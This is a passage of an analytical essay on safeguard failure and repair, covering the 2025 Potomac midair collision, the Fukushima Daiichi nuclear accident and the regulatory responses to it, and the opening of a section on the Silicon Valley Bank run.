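Homendy describes this as drift, which fits because both controllers and pilots had turned a check into a formality. A controller who heard "traffic in sight" thought the pilot had identified a particular airplane, but the pilot may have meant only that he expected to identify it.

Studies of drift usually lack a count of the times when nothing went wrong, but radar records provide one here. Between January 2018 and February 2025, they show 348 occasions when a helicopter on Route 1 or Route 4 came within 500 feet of an airplane, and 4,067 when one came within 1,000 feet. The FAA had not used the records to track such encounters before the accident. These totals are good evidence that the margins were thin, but weaker evidence of drift, because a total over seven years doesn't show whether close encounters were becoming more common. The finding of drift rests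 mainly on interviews and inspections.

After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or closing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that no one explained why it wasn't adopted. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that word only for places on the ground. The FAA was also supposed to review the chart every year, but it could produce no record of having done so.

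In May 2023, the radar centre, Potomac TRACON, asked to lower the airport's limit on arrivals in good weather, with airplanes landing northward, from 36 an hour to 32. Airlines had replaced small aircraft with larger ones that often could not use the shorter runways, so more of the traffic used runway 1. According to the tower's operations manager, district management called the request "too political" and told staff to drop it.

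Potomac TRACON already had a technical remedy, a metering system that spaces out arrivals by giving each airplane a time to reach a fixed point. Technicians had installed it 10 to 12 years earlier and controllers had trained on it, but the FAA had never switched it on, citing budget constraints and other priorities.

The tower's record-keeping rules became stricter and then looser within a year and a half. In January 2023, a new edition of its procedures required supervisors to log why they had combined or separated the helicopter and airplane positions. In June 2023, the tower stopped requiring them to log when they did so, and in June 2024 it dropped the requirement to give a reason. Homendy argues that having to write down a reason had made supervisors more likely to think about the risk. That is plausible, though inspectors had found in 2020 that the tower did not always keep the log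 when the rules required it. Because supervisors no longer had to record a reason, investigators could not find out why an earlier supervisor had combined the positions on the day of the accident.

Each of these weaknesses was visible to somebody, but two others were much better hidden. The Black Hawk's altimeter read differently once the rotor was turning, but mechanics and pilots checked it with the rotor still. The helicopter's transponder, which answers radar signals, should also have broadcast its position to other aircraft through a system called ADS-B. The transponder had not done so since the Army installed it in April 2023, because someone had set it up incorrectly. A check after installation should have caught the mistake, and the Army had no routine for checking again.

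The helicopter's transponder was not sending ADS-B broadcasts, but this did not contribute to the collision, because radar was still tracking the helicopter and the jet had no equipment to receive the broadcasts. The crew was not required to broadcast, since the Defense Department considered the route sensitive, although they had apparently tried to switch the function on. The fault made no difference partly because another safeguard, a receiver on the jet, was missing. If the jet had carried one, the lack of broadcasts might have mattered a good deal.

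Rising traffic contributed to several of the visible weaknesses. Too many arrivals shortened the gaps between airplanes, pushed some of them onto runway 33, kept controllers busy and made visual separation more tempting. This supports the objection to the Swiss cheese model that holes in different slices often have the same cause. But traffic doesn't explain everything, because the supervisor had the staff to separate the two positions and didn't think it necessary.

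### The last two minutes

At 8:43 p.m. the controller asked the crew of flight 5342 whether they could land on runway 33. The crew of the airplane ahead had just declined. The captain told his first officer, "I really don't want to," but they had the landing figures for that runway, and the captain agreed. By 8:46 the jet was south of the airport, with one airplane ahead of it and three behind it heading for runway 1. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from radar and the recorders on both aircraft.

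| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew that a jet at 1,200 feet, just south of the Wilson Bridge, is circling to runway 33. Interference removes the word "circling". The instructor reports the traffic in sight and asks for visual separation, which the controller approves. |
| 30 | The jet is turning left to line up with runway 33. |
| 26 | The conflict alert starts in the tower. |
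| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
| 19 | The jet's collision-avoidance system announces "Traffic, traffic". |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter presses a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocks most of the instruction. |
| 15 | The instructor says that he has an aircraft in sight and again asks for visual separation. The controller approves it. |
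| 6 | The instructor asks the pilot to move left. |
| 1 | The jet's pilots pull back hard on the controls. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide about 278 feet above the river. |

When the instructor first reported the traffic in sight, the jet was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five airplanes approaching from the south. The airplanes were miles apart, but through the goggles they would have looked like a tight cluster of lights. Investigators who tried the same task struggled to tell which light was nearest the bridge. The instructor answered almost at once, and Homendy reports the conclusion that he had not positively identified the jet and had probably picked the wrong light.

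The word "circling" might have told him that this airplane would turn away from the others. Without it, he had to infer the turn from the runway number. Only 5–7% of airplanes arriving from the south had landed on runway 33 in the previous year. He probably still expected a jet off to his right, heading for runway 1. Flight 5342 came from the left, outside his goggles' field of view when he looked straight ahead. His last request, to move left, would have taken the helicopter farther from traffic heading for runway 1.

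The conflict alert worked, and the controller responded about six seconds after it began, but he asked a question instead of issuing the safety alert that FAA rules called for. A safety alert gives the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend immediately. The investigators concluded that such an alert to either crew could have allowed that crew to avoid the collision. They also explained that a question was easier because the controller was overloaded, asking took less thought, and he had already heard the helicopter crew say they could see the jet. He had made the helicopter's instructor responsible for avoiding a collision, so he went back to the instructor when the alarm sounded.

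The same mistaken report may have reassured the jet's crew. The controller meant to tell them about the helicopter but never did. They could hear him tell the helicopter's crew to pass behind a CRJ, their type of airplane, and then approve visual separation. If they were listening, they had good reason to think that the helicopter's crew had seen them. Nothing they said on the recording shows whether they noticed the exchange.

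When "Traffic, traffic" sounded in the jet's cockpit, the two aircraft were about a nautical mile apart and closing at roughly 200 knots. The captain was turning onto the final approach, and the first officer was monitoring the approach and an airplane taking off from the crossing runway. Their training allowed them to look for the traffic but not to manoeuvre on the advisory alone. The collision-avoidance system gives instructions to climb or descend only above 900 feet, and the jet was at 448 feet, so the crew received none. Investigators simulated a newer system and found that letting it give such instructions down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%.

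The collision was a tightly coupled failure in Perrow's sense, because people had less than half a minute after the alarms to find and correct a mistake that had stood for a minute and a half. Correcting a single fault might have been enough to prevent it, as with the four failures that Perrow counted at Three Mile Island, so it does not show that weakening a safeguard always does more harm than strengthening one does good. The most promising corrections, such as moving Route 4 or allowing the climb instruction, didn't depend on anyone seeing anything. A separate helicopter controller would have helped less reliably, because he or she could have described the jet earlier and better, but the instructor would still have had to find it among the lights.

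The NTSB has not been entirely consistent about the role of human error. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision over the Potomac*, Homendy (2026) cited James Reason and Nancy Leveson and said that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". The formal verdict lists the FAA's route design, its neglect of warnings and its overreliance on visual separation first, but it also includes the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation and the tower team's performance as causes. The verdict is more convincing, because the instructor's answer mattered even though drift explains why he gave it.

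### Restrictions within weeks, equipment over years

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident. On 21 February 2025, 23 days after the accident, it cut arrivals in good weather to 30 an hour, below the 32 that Potomac TRACON had requested almost two years earlier. On 11 March, the NTSB urgently recommended closing the dangerous stretch of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use for landings. Three days later, the FAA removed that stretch from the chart and barred the use of runway 33 during certain helicopter flights. The NTSB judged that this went further than its recommendation.

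Both changes had been available for years. They were quick to make because one removed flights and the other removed a place where two paths crossed. Dulac and colleagues recommend this kind of strengthening, arguing that designers can remove needless connections instead of adding layers. But airlines lost landing capacity, and police, medical and other public-safety helicopters lost a direct route past the airport, which the FAA promised to replace. Before the accident, these losses were certain and the benefit was hard to see, but the FAA accepted them within a few weeks of the collision.

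The rest of the repair is much larger. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. The recommendations include yearly training for every controller, conflict alerts that distinguish urgent dangers from minor ones, limits on how long supervisors can work without a break, and a system for monitoring Army helicopter flights. One would bring back the log of combined positions and extend it to every tower in the country.

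Training can lapse even after an agency has delivered it. In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA to train controllers using two midair collisions from the previous year as examples. The FAA held a workshop on managing threats and errors in 2017, but the NTSB found that the material did not discuss those collisions or similar ones. The FAA said it planned nothing more, and in 2023 the NTSB closed the matter, classifying the FAA's response as unacceptable. According to Homendy, none of the controllers involved in the 2025 accident recognised the name of the method taught in the workshop, and investigators found no evidence that the FAA had offered it again.

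New equipment could have warned the jet's crew much earlier. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and the FAA has required it in the busiest airspace since 2020, with an exemption for sensitive military missions. ADS-B In receives such information and can show it to pilots or speak a warning. In a simulation of the accident, a cockpit system using ADS-B In gave the warning "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before impact and a second warning at 35 seconds. The jet's actual system gave only one warning, at 19 seconds, with no directions on where to look.

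A warning is useful only if the crew can hear it and has time to act on it. The helicopter pilots had tablets with an app that could have alerted them 48 seconds before impact. But Army pilots said they rarely looked at the tablets when flying low, and the app's alerts did not play through their helmets. The recommendation is therefore to equip both military and civilian aircraft with a cockpit display that gives audible warnings.

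After an airliner and a small plane collided in Indiana in 1969, killing 83 people, the NTSB called for a collision-avoidance system "in all civil aircraft". Airliners have since been fitted with TCAS, and flight 5342 had it, so not all of the time since then was delay. The argument over ADS-B In is more recent. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require it for air-tour operators in busy areas. In November 2024, two months before the Potomac collision, the FAA replied that the existing rules were adequate and that it would not pursue more. At the hearing after the Potomac collision, an FAA official said that the agency now supported a requirement.

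The FAA's slower work had made some progress by January 2026. Potomac TRACON had begun limited use of the metering system in October 2025, about nine months after the accident, and the FAA expected full use by March 2026. The FAA had also reopened the question of radio equipment that prevents one speaker from blocking another. A standard for this equipment had existed since 1994, but only one manufacturer had been approved. The agency had announced a single safety management system for all its operations. It also told the NTSB that it had made further changes to the helicopter chart, but the NTSB had not received the analysis behind them.

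The Army had done less. In August 2025, it warned Black Hawk pilots about altimeter errors on helicopters fitted with external fuel-tank supports, like the one in the accident, and told them to stay 50 feet below any ceiling. When the NTSB finished its analysis, the operator's manual still did not include the warning. After finding wrong transponder settings on several other helicopters, the Army had ordered a single inspection of its transponders but had no procedure for repeating it. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

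These dates only partly support the idea that safeguards weaken quickly and strengthen slowly. Weakening was slow here too. The metering system sat unused for a decade, and the reliance on visual separation became routine over years. Rules that someone can change with a decision offer the fairest comparison, and they seem to weaken and strengthen about equally quickly. The tower adopted its logging rule in one edition of its procedures and dropped it in another, and the FAA closed Route 4 in six weeks once it wanted to. Repairs are slow when they need money, new equipment or thousands of retrained people.

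Congress took longer than the FAA. In July 2026 the NTSB was still urging lawmakers to reconcile competing House and Senate bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). By 18 November the two chambers had agreed on ADS-B In but were still negotiating over military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). On 7 December the Senate Commerce Committee announced a final agreement among four committees (*Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The agreement includes a 2031 deadline for ADS-B In, changes to military aviation and reviews of helicopter routes (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*).

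The bill was not yet law, but lawmakers were ready to vote on it, according to Scripps News's *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). If it passes, the equipment will be due about six years after the collision. The requirement would cover military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace but exempt special high-security missions, according to the Associated Press story in the Little Apple Post's *Moran celebrates safety reform deal to prevent another DC midair collision* (2026). Its effect will depend largely on how the armed forces use that exemption, since the Defense Department had classed the Black Hawk's route as sensitive even though the crew was only conducting a flying test.

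## The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident, 2011

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. Three of its six reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Most of the plant's safeguards depended on electricity, just as most of the safeguards over the Potomac depended on a pilot seeing the right airplane. Nearly all the equipment that supplied the electricity stood where a single tsunami could flood it.

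### Five levels of defence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes nuclear safety standards, divides defence in depth into five levels. The descriptions below follow the IAEA's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*.

| Level | Aim | Main protections at the plant | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal events | Sound construction, grid power, sea walls | The earthquake cut the grid supply and the tsunami overtopped the walls |
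| 2 | Stop a disturbance from becoming an accident | Automatic controls, routine cooling | The reactors shut down, but the flood disabled most of the cooling |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers foresaw | Emergency generators, batteries, emergency cooling | The generators started, but the flood stopped all but one |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident and contain radioactive material | Vents, fire pumps, containment vessels | Venting and water came too late or failed, and three containments leaked |
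| 5 | Protect people from material that escapes | Emergency centre, evacuation, sheltering | The government evacuated everyone within 20 km |

### From earthquake to meltdown

The earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running, and sensors shut them down automatically. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already off for refuelling and maintenance. The shaking cut all outside power to the plant, and emergency diesel generators started in every unit. For most of the next hour, the plant worked as designed.

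The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the sea walls, which could withstand 5.5 metres, kept it out. About ten minutes later, a wave that ran up to 14–15 metres swept over them. It wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore, which cooled most of the generators, and it flooded the lower floors of the buildings behind. Much of the switchgear, the equipment that routes electricity around the plant, was in basements. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current, which drove their large pumps. Within 15 minutes, Units 1, 2 and 4 had also lost their batteries, which powered the instruments and many of the valves.

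The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, based its severe accident guidelines on the assumptions that alternating current would soon return and that battery power would always be available. The operators of Units 1 and 2 therefore had no procedure for losing both. They also could not see how much water covered the fuel.

At Unit 1, a safety feature meant to protect the containment probably kept the operators from cooling the core. The unit had an isolation condenser, which could cool the core for about eight hours without pumps by passing its steam through tanks of cold water. Minutes before the tsunami, the operators had closed a valve to stop the condenser, because procedures limited how fast they could cool the reactor. Other valves on the same pipes were designed to close automatically if they lost control power, to seal the containment. When the operators tried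 to restart the condenser at 18:18, it did not work, probably because those valves had shut. By then, nobody could see which valves were open.

The operators turned to level 4, planning to pump water into the reactors with fire engines. This could work only at pressures below about 8 bar, and Unit 1 was at about 70. To lower the pressure, they needed relief valves that ran on battery power and compressed air. Level 4 was meant to cope with the loss of level 3, but it depended on level 3's electricity. At Unit 3, workers eventually opened the relief valves with batteries taken from cars.

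| Unit | Electricity after the flood | When core cooling stopped | When the core began to melt or suffer damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Just before the flood | 4–5 hours after the flood |
| 2 | None | About 68 hours after the flood | About 76 hours after the flood |
| 3 | Batteries for about two days | About 35 hours after the flood | About 43 hours after the flood |

Unit 2 lasted longest although it had lost all its electrical power. Its cooling pump ran on steam from the reactor, and the operators had started it before the wave arrived. The pump was designed to run for at least four hours, and it ran for 68 without anyone controlling it.

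The reactors also damaged one another. Overheated fuel produced hydrogen, which leaked into the buildings. On the afternoon of 12 March, nearly a day after Unit 1 lost power, workers finished connecting a seawater hose and a temporary power supply to it. Within minutes, the building exploded and damaged the hose and the power supply. An explosion at Unit 3 on 14 March shut a vent valve that workers had opened in advance at Unit 2, and they could not reopen it. Hydrogen from Unit 3 also travelled through shared ventilation into Unit 4, which had no fuel in its reactor, and blew up that building. These failures took hours or days to spread, rather than the seconds usually associated with Perrow's idea of tight coupling, but the staff had so little light, power and information that the extra time was of limited use.

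### The one generator that kept running

The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators, two for each unit and a third for Unit 6. Ten used seawater for cooling, and the other three, at Units 2, 4 and 6, used air. Because the cooling differed, the accident was a rough natural experiment in what makes a backup independent.

The ten water-cooled generators could not keep running after the tsunami destroyed their pumps. All three air-cooled generators appeared to have escaped damage, but those serving Units 2 and 4 sent their electricity through switchgear in a basement that flooded. Only Unit 6's air-cooled generator, in a separate building on higher ground, kept supplying power. Replacing water cooling with air removed the shared dependence on pumps but left a shared weakness in switchgear that could flood. A beta-factor calculation based on ordinary breakdowns would have missed both weaknesses,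 because neither had caused the generators to fail together before the tsunami.

Unit 6's generator also saved Unit 5. Nearly a decade earlier, TEPCO had installed cables that let the two units share power. Workers completed the connection about 16½ hours after the blackout, and both reactors were in a safe, cold state by 20 March. TEPCO had installed such links only within pairs of units, so the surviving generator could not supply Units 1 to 4. Korkali and colleagues found the same effect in their simulated power grid, where connections could provide support as well as spread failures.

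Units 5 and 6 had also been shut down for some time, so their fuel gave off less heat. Pumps did not get water into Unit 5's reactor until 05:30 on 14 March, more than 60 hours after the flood, whereas Unit 1's core had lasted four or five hours. If Unit 5 had been running on the day of the earthquake, a cable that took 16½ hours to connect might have been connected too late.

The main buildings of the Onagawa plant, about 120 km up the coast and closer to the epicentre, stayed above the tsunami by less than a metre. The wave reached about 13 metres there, and the buildings stood at 14.8 metres before the earthquake lowered the ground by about one metre. The IAEA reports that every operating reactor at Onagawa and the three other plants along the coast shut down safely.

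Onagawa's higher site was only part of the reason it avoided a similar accident. One of its five outside power lines survived, and seawater still got into a basement through an opening in a pump pit and disabled two of Unit 2's three generators. But the plant's history suggests that building high was a good decision. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, at first expected a tsunami of only about 3 metres and chose the high site anyway. At Fukushima Daiichi, the ground originally stood about 35 metres above the sea. The builders dug it down to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4, which made it cheaper to pump up seawater and put the reactors on firmer rock, where they were better protected against earthquakes. This also left the reactors more exposed to floods, and nobody could raise the ground again once they were built.

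### Nine years of higher estimates

TEPCO's original design allowed for a wave of 3.1 metres, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. Engineers elsewhere also relied on historical records at the time, but unlike the designers of Units 1 and 2, they usually added a margin by assuming that the worst recorded earthquake struck closer to the site.

Estimates of tsunami height at the plant rose from 2002 onwards. TEPCO reports that a method published that year by Japan's civil engineering society gave heights of 5.4 to 6.1 metres. The company responded by raising the motors of some pumps. But the method assumed that no tsunami-producing earthquake would start in the part of the offshore trench facing the plant. In the same year, a government research body warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could start anywhere along that trench.

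The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami prompted utilities and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), to hold a study session in 2006. According to The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012), a paper from August 2006 recorded that a 14-metre wave could flood the turbine buildings and disable the power equipment. TEPCO's best-known trial calculation, in 2008, applied the government body's warning to the plant and produced a wave of around 15 metres, almost exactly the height of the tsunami that struck three years later.

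TEPCO, NISA and others decided that the result needed more study, and the utilities asked the civil engineers to review it. The review was still under way in March 2011. TEPCO had taken no interim precautions, and NISA had not asked for any. Some would have been fairly cheap. The IAEA mentions watertight compartments and placing key equipment higher up, either of which could have kept some electricity on without a taller sea wall.

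The 15-metre estimate was less decisive at the time than it looks in hindsight. It was one of several calculations, and Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake was credible there. But the estimate assumed an earthquake of only magnitude 8.3. It was also already clear from earlier incidents that nuclear plants were vulnerable to flooding. In 1991, a corroded pipe at Unit 1 leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour, and some of it entered the room housing the emergency power system. A storm surge flooded two French reactors in 1999, and the 2004 tsunami swamped seawater pumps at an Indian plant.

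TEPCO did act on dangers it had experienced. After an earthquake damaged its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, it took about three years to add protections at Fukushima Daiichi, including a quake-resistant emergency centre, which opened in July 2010, and a connection for fire engines. Staff used both during the accident. TEPCO spent about as long asking for further study of the risk of a large tsunami, which was known only from calculations.

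This history fits the idea of drift only loosely, because the plant had been vulnerable since its construction. The evidence about the risk changed, but nobody lowered the sea walls or gradually accepted a thinner safety margin, as NASA did from flight to flight with the shuttle's O-rings. Fukushima therefore better supports the claim that weaknesses stay hidden, or at least unaddressed, than the claim that safeguards weaken quickly.

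### What the two inquiries disagree about

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own commission, which published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* in 2012. Its findings on the earthquake and on blame differ from those in the IAEA's report.

The commission thought that the earthquake might have damaged safety equipment at Unit 1, including one of its emergency power systems. The IAEA found no sign that the shaking had affected the main safety features. If the commission was right, a plant on higher ground could still have lost its cooling. Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, later examined the electrical records and concluded that flooding had disabled the power system, because the switchboard lost voltage at roughly the time that water reached Unit 1's turbine building. That seems to settle the question for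 the power system.

According to the IAEA, the company, the regulator and the government shared a basic assumption that Japanese plants were too robust for such an accident. The Diet commission called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" and attributed it to collusion between the same three parties. Either could explain why nobody acted, but the commission's harsher account is more convincing. TEPCO and NISA had the 15-metre estimate, so they cannot simply have failed to imagine a large wave. The IAEA also reports that officials sometimes left regulations alone, or avoided complex drills, for fear that the public would think the plants unsafe, which suggests they were protecting the plants' reputation for safety as well as believing in it.

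NISA was in a poor position to object. It was attached to an agency whose work included promoting nuclear energy. The law fixed the type and frequency of its inspections, and its periodic safety reviews did not require companies to reassess flood or earthquake hazards. In 2007, an IAEA mission suggested changes, including legal requirements for severe accidents, but they had little effect.

### Rebuilding in Japan

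The NRA replaced NISA in September 2012, 18 months after the accident, and its new rules came into force in 2013. They require companies to reassess earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanoes, tornadoes and forest fires, to guard against flooding inside buildings, and to prepare for a long loss of power. Companies must also consider how one event could disable every safety function at once. Precautions against severe accidents, which had been voluntary since 1992, became compulsory. Companies in Japan and abroad bought portable generators and pumps, which they can store away from the reactors and connect where needed. This makes the portable equipment more independent than fixed equipment, but workers still have to move it through debris after an accident.

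Building to the new standard took much longer than writing it. Japan had 54 power reactors before the accident. Operators restarted the first under the new rules, at Sendai, in August 2015. By January 2026 they had restarted 15, including TEPCO's first, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Onagawa's Unit 2, protected by a new sea wall 29 metres high, did not restart until October 2024, even though the tsunami had not damaged the plant's fuel.

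Those 13 years partly reflect how much harder it became to prove that a plant was safe once the old assumptions had gone. Before 2011, a reactor could run because nobody had shown that a large wave was likely, but after the accident its owner had to show that the plant could survive one. Lawsuits, local politics and the regulator's backlog also added delay, so the period doesn't measure how long it takes to make a reactor safer. Some reactors never restarted because their owners judged the upgrades too expensive.

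### Rewriting the American rules, 2025–2026

The United States has moved in the other direction. On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Proposed rules were due within nine months and final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. As of 12 March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 rule changes, three of them complete.

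The early changes were mostly procedural. In November 2025 the NRC repealed some of its rules of practice with immediate effect, saying they conflicted with or duplicated other law (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice*, 2025). From January 2026, a rule made under a separate order gave some regulations conditional expiry dates. In May the NRC gained more freedom over how it holds the hearings required for a licence (NRC, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026). In October it finalised a rule meant to settle most contested licensing cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

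The NRC made the first major change to the reactor regulations themselves on 22 October 2026, less than seven months after proposing it on 2 April. The rule lets companies support an application with test data from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

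The NRC announced larger changes as proposals. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing, proposed in July. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a September proposal to change licensing and oversight for existing and new plants. The NRC's March schedule also included a rewrite of its radiation-protection rules.

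Two changes directly concern defence in depth. One is a new federal policy on iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine and belong to level 5. Morgan Lewis reports that the policy is meant to reflect newer evidence about how well the tablets work and to reduce waste in buying them. The other, announced on 12 November 2026, narrows the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that Congress established to check reactor hazards. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. Its chairman supported the change.

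The rules under revision had accumulated over about seventy years. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued its first reactor licensing rules in 1956 and its first radiation standards in 1957. Later additions followed Three Mile Island and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most of those seventy years passed between rules, not in writing them, so they are not a fair comparison with the 18 months of revision. For example, the requirement to assess the impact of a large aircraft took less than two years from proposal to final rule in 2009. In March 2026, the NRC planned to issue a sunset rule for it that April. The times needed to create and repeal a single rule are much closer, as they were with the control tower's log at Reagan National.

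#### Cost, delay and low doses

Supporters think American regulation has made nuclear power needlessly slow and expensive. According to the executive order, only two reactors approved since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Slow licensing can also harm safety, since a coal plant may keep running if no reactor is built to replace it. The NRC (2026) describes its reforms as "speed without sacrificing safety" and notes that they build on the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which had bipartisan support.

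Supporters of reform also object to how the rules treat small doses of radiation. American standards are based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and reaches zero only at zero dose. The usual estimate is a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert. At that rate, a dose of 1 millisievert, the yearly limit for the public from a licensed plant, would cause one death among 20,000 people, of whom several thousand would die of cancer anyway. No study could easily detect an effect that small. Plants must also keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, a principle that supporters of reform say encourages spending on trivial risks. The executive order directed the NRC to reconsider both the model and this principle.

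The Fukushima accident gives some support to the argument that excessive fear of low radiation doses can kill people. Local authorities have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the stress and disruption that followed the disaster, much of it from the evacuation. The radiation has had no comparable observed effect on residents.

Critics reply that a risk can exist even if it is undetectable. The US National Academies endorsed the linear model in a major review in 2006, and in 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon it. A study of about 310,000 nuclear workers, published in 2023, found that cancer deaths rose with dose even at fairly low total exposures. The evidence still favours the linear model as a basis for limits, but people can reasonably disagree about how much money is worth spending to avoid each millisievert. Evacuation planners could also weigh the danger of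 moving frail people without changing the model.

The other main worry among critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, is the NRC's independence. The president dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, and the White House now reviews the agency's rules. Japan's experience makes this a serious objection, because NISA had competent staff and access to the wave estimates but lacked the authority and independence to insist on anything. More than two dozen rule changes also have the same deadline, which gives them a shared weakness because the same hurried staff must check them all.

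Shorter hearings and shared test data seem unlikely to do much harm if the NRC keeps checking each design. The narrower role for the advisory committee is more worrying, because Fukushima Daiichi used a familiar design and the problem involved new information about an old site. The committee may still examine "emerging safety issues", which would cover a similar case if someone recognised it as one.

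Accident records will not settle the argument soon. The United States has about 94 power reactors. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage each year, the country should expect one such accident roughly every 106 years. If looser rules tripled the risk, the average wait would still be about 35 years. Smaller failures would give a much earlier warning. Ma and colleagues found that common-cause events at American plants had fallen to about three a year. A rise to ten would probably be obvious within a year or two, if the plants kept reporting them.

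## The run on Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), based in Santa Clara, California, held money for technology start-ups and their investors. On Thursday 9 March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion, and California's banking regulator closed it the next morning. People can start a bank run merely by expecting one, whereas the tsunami at Fukushima would have flooded the generators whatever anyone believed. A bank's main safeguards also work best while its customers stay calm.

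### Five safeguards and one assumption

Depositors can withdraw most of their money from a bank on demand, but the bank puts that money into loans and bonds that pay back over years.

| Safeguard | What it does | How it relies on depositors staying |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, the amount by which assets exceed debts | Absorbs losses | The accounts can ignore falls in the price of some bonds, but only while the bank can afford to keep them |
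| Liquid assets, such as cash and bonds that sell easily | Pay for withdrawals | The bank holds enough for the withdrawals it expects, not for everyone |
| Deposit insurance | Repays up to $250,000 per depositor | Gives larger depositors little reason to stay |
| Stress tests | Estimate losses in a severe recession | They cover losses over about two years, not a run over two days |
| Supervision | Examiners find weaknesses and demand repairs | Repairs take months, and examiners work in confidence |

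### Why running can be rational

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the best-known model of a bank run in 1983. In a simplified version, ten depositors each have $100 in the bank. The bank keeps $300 in cash and spends $700 on bonds that will pay $770 in a year. It promises each depositor either $100 on demand or $105 after a year. If it sells bonds early, it gets 80 cents for each dollar it paid.

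If nobody withdraws, the bank will have $1,070 after a year and owe $1,050. If five people withdraw now, it pays them $300 from its cash and $200 from selling bonds it bought for $250. Its remaining bonds will pay $495, which is $99 for each of the five who waited.

| How many of the other nine withdraw | What a depositor gets by waiting | What a depositor gets by withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $105 | $100 |
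| 4 | $105 | $100 |
| 5 | $99 | $100 |
| 7 | $73 | $100 |
| 9 | $0 | $86 on average |

A depositor should wait if she expects four others to withdraw, but should withdraw too if she expects five. The bonds are equally sound either way. The bank can be healthy or failing under the same conditions, like the networks that Majdandzic and colleagues studied. A government can prevent the failure by guaranteeing the $105. Waiting is then better whatever the others do, so nobody runs and the guarantee costs nothing.

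Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, contrast this account with a rival one, in which depositors run because the bank really is weak. SVB's depositors had both reasons to run.

### Bonds worth less than they cost

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as investors invested heavily in start-ups, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds backed by the US government. The borrowers were almost certain to repay, but a bond's price falls when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, raised its rate from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% that December.

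According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, the bonds that SVB intended to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in the relevant rates would cut their value by about 6%. On a portfolio of $91 billion, that is roughly $5.7 billion. At the end of 2022, according to the company's annual report, the bonds were worth about $76 billion at market prices, $15 billion less than their value in the accounts. Before tax, that loss was almost as large as the bank's capital of $15.5 billion.

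SVB could leave the loss out of its accounts because it planned to hold the bonds. If it had sold some of them, it would generally have had to revalue all of them at market prices. Two safeguards, the bank's capital and its supply of cash, therefore depended on the same bonds, and the bank could not freely sell them for cash without wiping out most of its capital. Meanwhile, its main official capital ratio was 12%, above the 10% average for other large banks.

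If SVB had held the bonds, it would still have taken the loss, but gradually through poor profits. It would have earned low interest on them for years while paying more to keep its depositors. SVB was therefore weaker than the bank in the example, which was sound unless its depositors ran.

### Weaker rules for a growing bank

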